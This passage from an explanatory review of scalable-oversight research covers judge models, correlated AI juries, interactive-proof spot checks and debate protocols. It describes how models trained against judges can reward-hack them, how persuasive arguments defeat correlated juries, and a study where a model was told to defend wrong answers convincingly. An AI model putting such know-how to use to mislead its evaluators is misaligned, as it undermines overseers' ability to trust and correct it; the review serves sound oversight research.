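Engels and colleagues' ratings and Wang's training runs are evidence against the idea that only the capability gap matters. They make it reasonable to invest in better judges, but they don't show that a good judge can withstand a much stronger system trained to win its approval, because Engels and colleagues did no training and Wang's runs included no system much stronger than its judge.

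A more decisive experiment would train perhaps five sizes of model against five sizes of judge, in every combination, so that some judges were far weaker than the model and others far stronger. If only the gap matters, combinations with the same gap should show hacking of similar speed and depth, whatever the judge's size. If only the judge's skill matters, the speed and depth of hacking should be about the same for a given judge against every model. The results might well fall between the two, and would then show how much a judge has to improve to keep up with a given improvement in the model.

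The models and judges should come from one family, with a second family as a check, because Wang's judges differed so much between families. The problems need known answers and should be hard enough that every model could improve if the reward were accurate. Researchers should also measure how well each judge solves problems separately from how well it checks answers. Tests of debate should vary the critic too, because in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* the critic's advantage over the judge predicted the benefit of debate better than the judge's ability alone.

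This would take fairly little computing with small models. Wang's whole study took about 67 hours on a single A100, a chip widely used for AI. The combinations that matter most for oversight, in which a highly capable model trains against a much weaker judge, would take far more.

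## Juries and checks that do not depend on being convinced

Developers could have several judges vote, hoping that an argument that misleads one won't mislead the rest. They could also accept a claim only if it passes certain checks, however convincing it sounds.

### What a majority vote adds

Suppose five judges are each right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three of them are right is

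10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

If one argument moves all five judges alike, they are right or wrong together, and the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as a single judge. Real juries fall somewhere between this case and one where the judges err independently. In the table, a correlation of 0 means the judges err independently and 1 means they always err together.

| Correlation between the judges' errors | How often the majority of five is right |
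|---|---|
| 0 | 84% |
| 0.1 | 79% |
| 0.2 | 76% |
| 0.5 | 72% |
| 0.7 | 71% |
| 0.95 | 70% |

A correlation of only 0.2 removes about half of the benefit. The table uses a standard statistical model for correlated votes. Yang, Hou and Yang tested it on real AI juries in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (July 2026), building each jury by sampling one AI model several times. On 419 deliberately tricky comparisons between two answers, the error correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for juries of Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for juries of MiniMax models. The statistical model predicted the juries' accuracy to within 2 percentage points, while predictions that assumed independence were typically off by 8 or 9. For the smallest Qwen3 model, one vote was right 46.3% of the time and a majority of five 48.2%.

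Juries that combined models from different families also did worse than independent judges would have done.

### Nine models, about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much a mixed jury is worth. Nine models from seven developers read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. There were 1,000 pairs, each labelled by 100 people, and the most common human label counted as the right answer. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, a jury of k judges is worth about

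k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. Here φ was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes. However many judges of this kind a developer added, the total could never exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6.

The jury was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and its best member was right on 71.8%. A jury of independent judges with the same individual weaknesses would have been right on about 94%. On three other sets of questions, the best member beat the whole jury by 2.5 to 6.5 points, though nobody could have identified that member without knowing the right answers. More sophisticated ways to combine the votes recovered at most 11% of the shortfall.

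Choosing judges from different companies lowered the correlation between them only slightly. The average correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same company and 0.39 for two from different companies. The most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the average to 0.46. A developer who wants a diverse jury therefore has to measure the correlation on questions with known answers.

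Agreement was also weaker evidence than it looked. All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Nobody had written these sentences to mislead a jury. A system trained against a jury would gain most from arguments that work on several members at once, so training would probably make the judges' errors more correlated.

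By the same measure, Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people is worth four to six independent votes. This comparison is biased in people's favour because it counted the majority's answer as correct. A mistake shared by most people would not have counted as an error, and a persuasive system would exploit those shared mistakes.

### Secret votes and discussion

If judges discuss a case, a judge who notices a flaw can tell the others, but a confident mistake can also spread. Voting in secret preserves whatever independence the judges have.

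*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested juries and discussion panels of small models that checked students' answers against a reference solution. The best single judge was right 89.55% of the time, and the best of ten three-member juries 89.61%. In the discussion panels, three judges criticised each other's verdicts for up to five rounds. Every panel did worse than its strongest member alone, the best panel of different models by 3.3 points. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a yes-or-no verdict gives judges little to discuss, so a confident judge who is wrong can convert one who is right.

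In the audit by Yang and colleagues, discussion seems to help. The accuracy of the smallest Qwen3 model rose by up to 32 points after it debated a case with a much stronger judge. But when the software could not read a first-round verdict, it recorded a vote for the first answer, and the researchers did not log how often this happened. Much of the gain could also come from the weaker model deferring to the stronger one. A slightly larger Qwen3 model paired with GLM-5.1 reached 89.7%, almost the same as GLM-5.1 scored alone.

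Carro and colleagues found that discussion helped some mixed AI panels but did not clearly help people, so the best procedure may depend on who is on the panel. A secret vote before any discussion takes little effort and lets an overseer see which way the discussion moved people. The vote can't restore the independence that judges lose when they all read the same persuasive argument.

Juries can rule on any question, including contested ones, because they need no agreed method for finding the answer. But without such a method, each judge has only their own opinion to vote on.

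### Accepting a claim only after it passes checks

In an interactive proof, an idea from computer science, a weak verifier questions a powerful adviser it doesn't trust. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, from September 2026, applies this to a person questioning a language model. In its main example, a model has drawn up a conference schedule and says that it contains no conflicts. The organiser reviews it as follows:

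1. Before the conversation, the organiser lists every requirement that the schedule has to meet, such as that a speaker's two sessions don't overlap.
2. The organiser picks a requirement at random and asks the model for the relevant entries.
3. The organiser compares those entries with the original records. If they don't match, or they reveal a conflict, the organiser rejects the schedule.
4. Otherwise, the organiser repeats the process with a new random requirement. After a set number of passes, the organiser accepts the schedule. If time runs out first, the organiser rejects it.

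The model can argue as well as it likes, but it can't change the list, the random choice or the records. Let d be the smallest chance that a correctly performed check exposes a false claim. With 100 requirements and a single conflict, d is 1/100. Let c be the smallest chance that the organiser performs a check correctly. A false claim then passes each check with probability at most

b = 1 − cd

To decide when to stop, the organiser keeps a running score that starts at 1. Each pass divides the score by b, and a failure sets it to zero. If the organiser will tolerate a 5% chance of accepting a false claim, the score has to reach 1/0.05, or 20.

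This works because a false claim can't raise the score on average. The score is divided by b with probability at most b, and otherwise falls to zero. A score that is never negative and averages no more than 1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20. This limit holds whatever the model says and however it adapts to earlier questions.

True claims can fail too, because the model may cite the wrong record or the organiser may misread the right one. A true claim passes all n checks with probability at least (ac)ⁿ, where a is the probability that the model answers adequately. The table assumes a 5% limit on false acceptance, an organiser who performs 99% of checks correctly and a model that always answers adequately.

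| Chance that one check exposes a false claim | Passes needed | Guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 5 | 95% |
| 1 in 4 | 11 | 90% |
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 75% |
| 1 in 100 | 302 | 5% |

A standard test of whether two matrices (grids of numbers) were multiplied correctly has the odds in the top row. The verifier multiplies both sides of the equation by a random list of zeros and ones, and misses a wrong product at most half the time. The bottom row is the conference schedule with one conflict among 100 requirements, where it would be better for the organiser to check the whole list once. If the organiser performs only 90% of checks correctly, the number of passes needed rises to 332. If the organiser also spends four out of five questions following up suspicions, it rises to 1,663, because only the random checks have a known chance of finding a conflict.

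So random checks work well when a false claim has to be wrong in many places, and badly when one hidden flaw is enough.

### What the guarantee needs

The guarantee applies to one fixed claim that is definitely true or false. It doesn't cover a system that keeps revising and resubmitting its claim. If each of 20 false versions had an independent 5% chance of being accepted, there would be a 64% chance that at least one was accepted.

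The chance that a check exposes a false claim has to follow from the task itself, as it does when the organiser picks at random from a complete list. The organiser's reliability is harder to establish because it has to hold for every reply the model might give, including accurate records laid out in a confusing way. An average success rate from ordinary trials wouldn't show that, and the researchers have not yet tested the method with people. A model that can't change the records may still be able to manipulate people into misreading them.

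In their simulations, one model questioned another without prescribed checks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended wrong answers to 198 difficult science questions, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 6% of those answers. When Sonnet was also told to keep up a convincing defence against a smaller model, Haiku accepted 9%. On a harder exam, where Sonnet was not told to mislead, Haiku accepted 32% of its wrong first answers and 25% of its right ones, so Haiku's approval was no evidence that an answer was right. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better when it questioned GPT-5.5 on the same exam, accepting 37% of wrong first answers and 74% of right ones.

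The method suits schedules, calculations, formal proofs and claims that people can check against reliable records, but not contested judgments or matters of taste. Even where it applies, people have to decide without help whether the list of requirements is complete, whether it captures what they care about and whether the records are accurate.

### Spot-checking human judgments

Chen and colleagues extend random checks to calculations that rely on human judgments, such as whether each passage of a long contract is correct. The model commits in advance to a set of human answers and proves that its conclusion follows from them. People then check a few of these answers, chosen at random.

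If the conclusion would still hold with errors in up to 5% of the answers, it can be false only if more than 5% are wrong. Checking 59 answers at random would then find at least one error 95% of the time, however long the contract was. If the conclusion depends on every answer, all of them have to be checked. Other researchers have proved that no method of this kind works for every calculation.

Chen and colleagues suggest making conclusions more robust by rephrasing questions or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. As with juries, this removes random mistakes but not the ones people share. Their proofs treat whatever a person answers as correct, so the method still relies on unaided human judgment for every answer that people check.

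### Letting the challenger overrule people

To allow for human answers that are wrong, the rule in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* lets Bob, who challenges Alice's claim, overrule people on a fraction ε of questions. A debate under this rule has five steps:

1. Alice and Bob receive the statement.
2. The developers save a copy of Bob. For any question, this copy can say whether Bob would overrule people on it. The developers reset the copy after each use, so it can't change its answers to suit the debate.
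3. The developers test the copy on randomly chosen questions to make sure that it overrules people on no more than a fraction ε of them.
4. Alice and Bob debate. When they reach a question for people to answer, the human answer stands unless the copy overrules it, in which case Bob supplies whatever answer he likes.
5. Alice wins only if her argument succeeds despite Bob's changes.

If Alice's case depends on human errors, and people make no more errors than the rule allows, Bob can replace all of the wrong answers it relies on with correct ones. He doesn't have to convince a judge with faulty reasoning that a human answer was wrong.

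Suppose there are only 100 questions, all equally common, each about whether a different study supports a drug. Alice claims that more than half of the studies support it, and people say that 67 of them do. If ε is 5%, Bob can reverse five of those answers, but Alice still wins with 62. He would need to reverse 17 to defeat her. If people had said that only 51 studies supported the drug, he would need to reverse only one.

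Real debates involve too many possible questions for Bob to list, so the protocol uses a saved copy. But the copy has to be ready to rule on questions that Bob hasn't yet considered. Irving thought it might be possible to build up the copy's decisions during the debate, but was not sure how, because different lines of argument can lead to overlapping questions.

### Objections to the ε rule

Wei Dai asked how anyone could set ε by experiment when many of the questions have no known right answer. Irving suggested consulting expert teams and tuning ε to keep the system useful. But expert teams can reveal only the mistakes that more time and knowledge would correct, not the ones that experts share, and tuning could leave ε well below people's true error rate.

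Dai also asked which true claims would survive the rule, since it can block them on specialised topics. He imagined replacing people with an oracle that always knows whether a computer program will eventually stop, and asking it about one program. Bob could overrule every answer about that program, so Alice would lose even when she was right, unless she could prove the result herself.

In the drug example, if the 100 studies were among a million equally common questions, an ε of 0.1% would let Bob overrule 1,000 answers, including those about all 100 studies. Irving's reply to Dai discussed how to set ε but left this problem open.

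Developers could instead measure ε on the questions that trained debaters ask, where the studies would make up a much larger share. But people may be wrong about far more of these questions than about everyday ones, and the mix of questions would change as training continued.

Roger Dearnaley raised a different objection. People make more mistakes when tired, rushed or manipulated, and manipulation tends to push their mistakes in a particular direction. The rule allows for this bias, because Bob may overrule any kind of error, but it fails if the extra mistakes take the total above ε. An error rate measured on rested people answering neutral questions might therefore be too low for people who have just spent an hour with a persuasive system.

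The protocol works best for conclusions supported by many separate judgments across a broad field. Its protection depends on people being right about the questions that Bob doesn't overrule, and on someone choosing a suitable ε and set of questions to measure it on.

### How fragile an argument may be

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) avoids having to choose that set by looking only at the argument Alice presents. She breaks her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can then either show that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, in which case Alice loses at once, or pick a subclaim to debate further. A person judges the last subclaim.

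Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the papers in a field support her claim, and the claim is true if a majority do. If the claim is false, she must have misdescribed at least one sixth of all the papers as supporting it. Bob picks one at random from the two thirds she listed, so he has at least a (1/6)/(2/3), or 1 in 4, chance of finding a misdescribed paper. If she instead says that 50 of 99 papers support her, the claim could be false with only one paper misdescribed, and Bob would have only a 1 in 50 chance of picking it.

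These odds correspond to the stability measure ρ from prover-estimator debate, which is 4 in the first example and 50 in the second. If the argument has d levels, Bob reaches a false statement with probability at least 1/ρ^d each time he works down the argument. With a ρ of 4 and three levels, that probability is 1 in 64. Each attempt takes one human judgment, so 191 judgments would give a 95% chance of exposing a false claim. If each claim split into 99 subclaims at every level, checking everything would take almost a million judgments.

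This protocol's guarantee holds for each individual question, while that of prover-estimator debate holds on average over many. Li and colleagues also prove that the number of attempts must grow in proportion to ρ^d in any protocol that has access to human judgments but no information about how people reach them.

An honest Alice will lose if her best argument is fragile, for example if exactly 50 of the 99 papers support her. Li and colleagues consider this reasonable, because people should be suspicious of a conclusion that rests on fuzzy judgments if one mistake could overturn it. The method therefore applies to questions with plenty of separate evidence, but not to long chains of reasoning in which every step is essential.

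It also needs people to recognise a false subclaim when Bob shows them one. If all the papers relied on the same flawed method and reviewers didn't know it was flawed, every paper Bob picked would pass.
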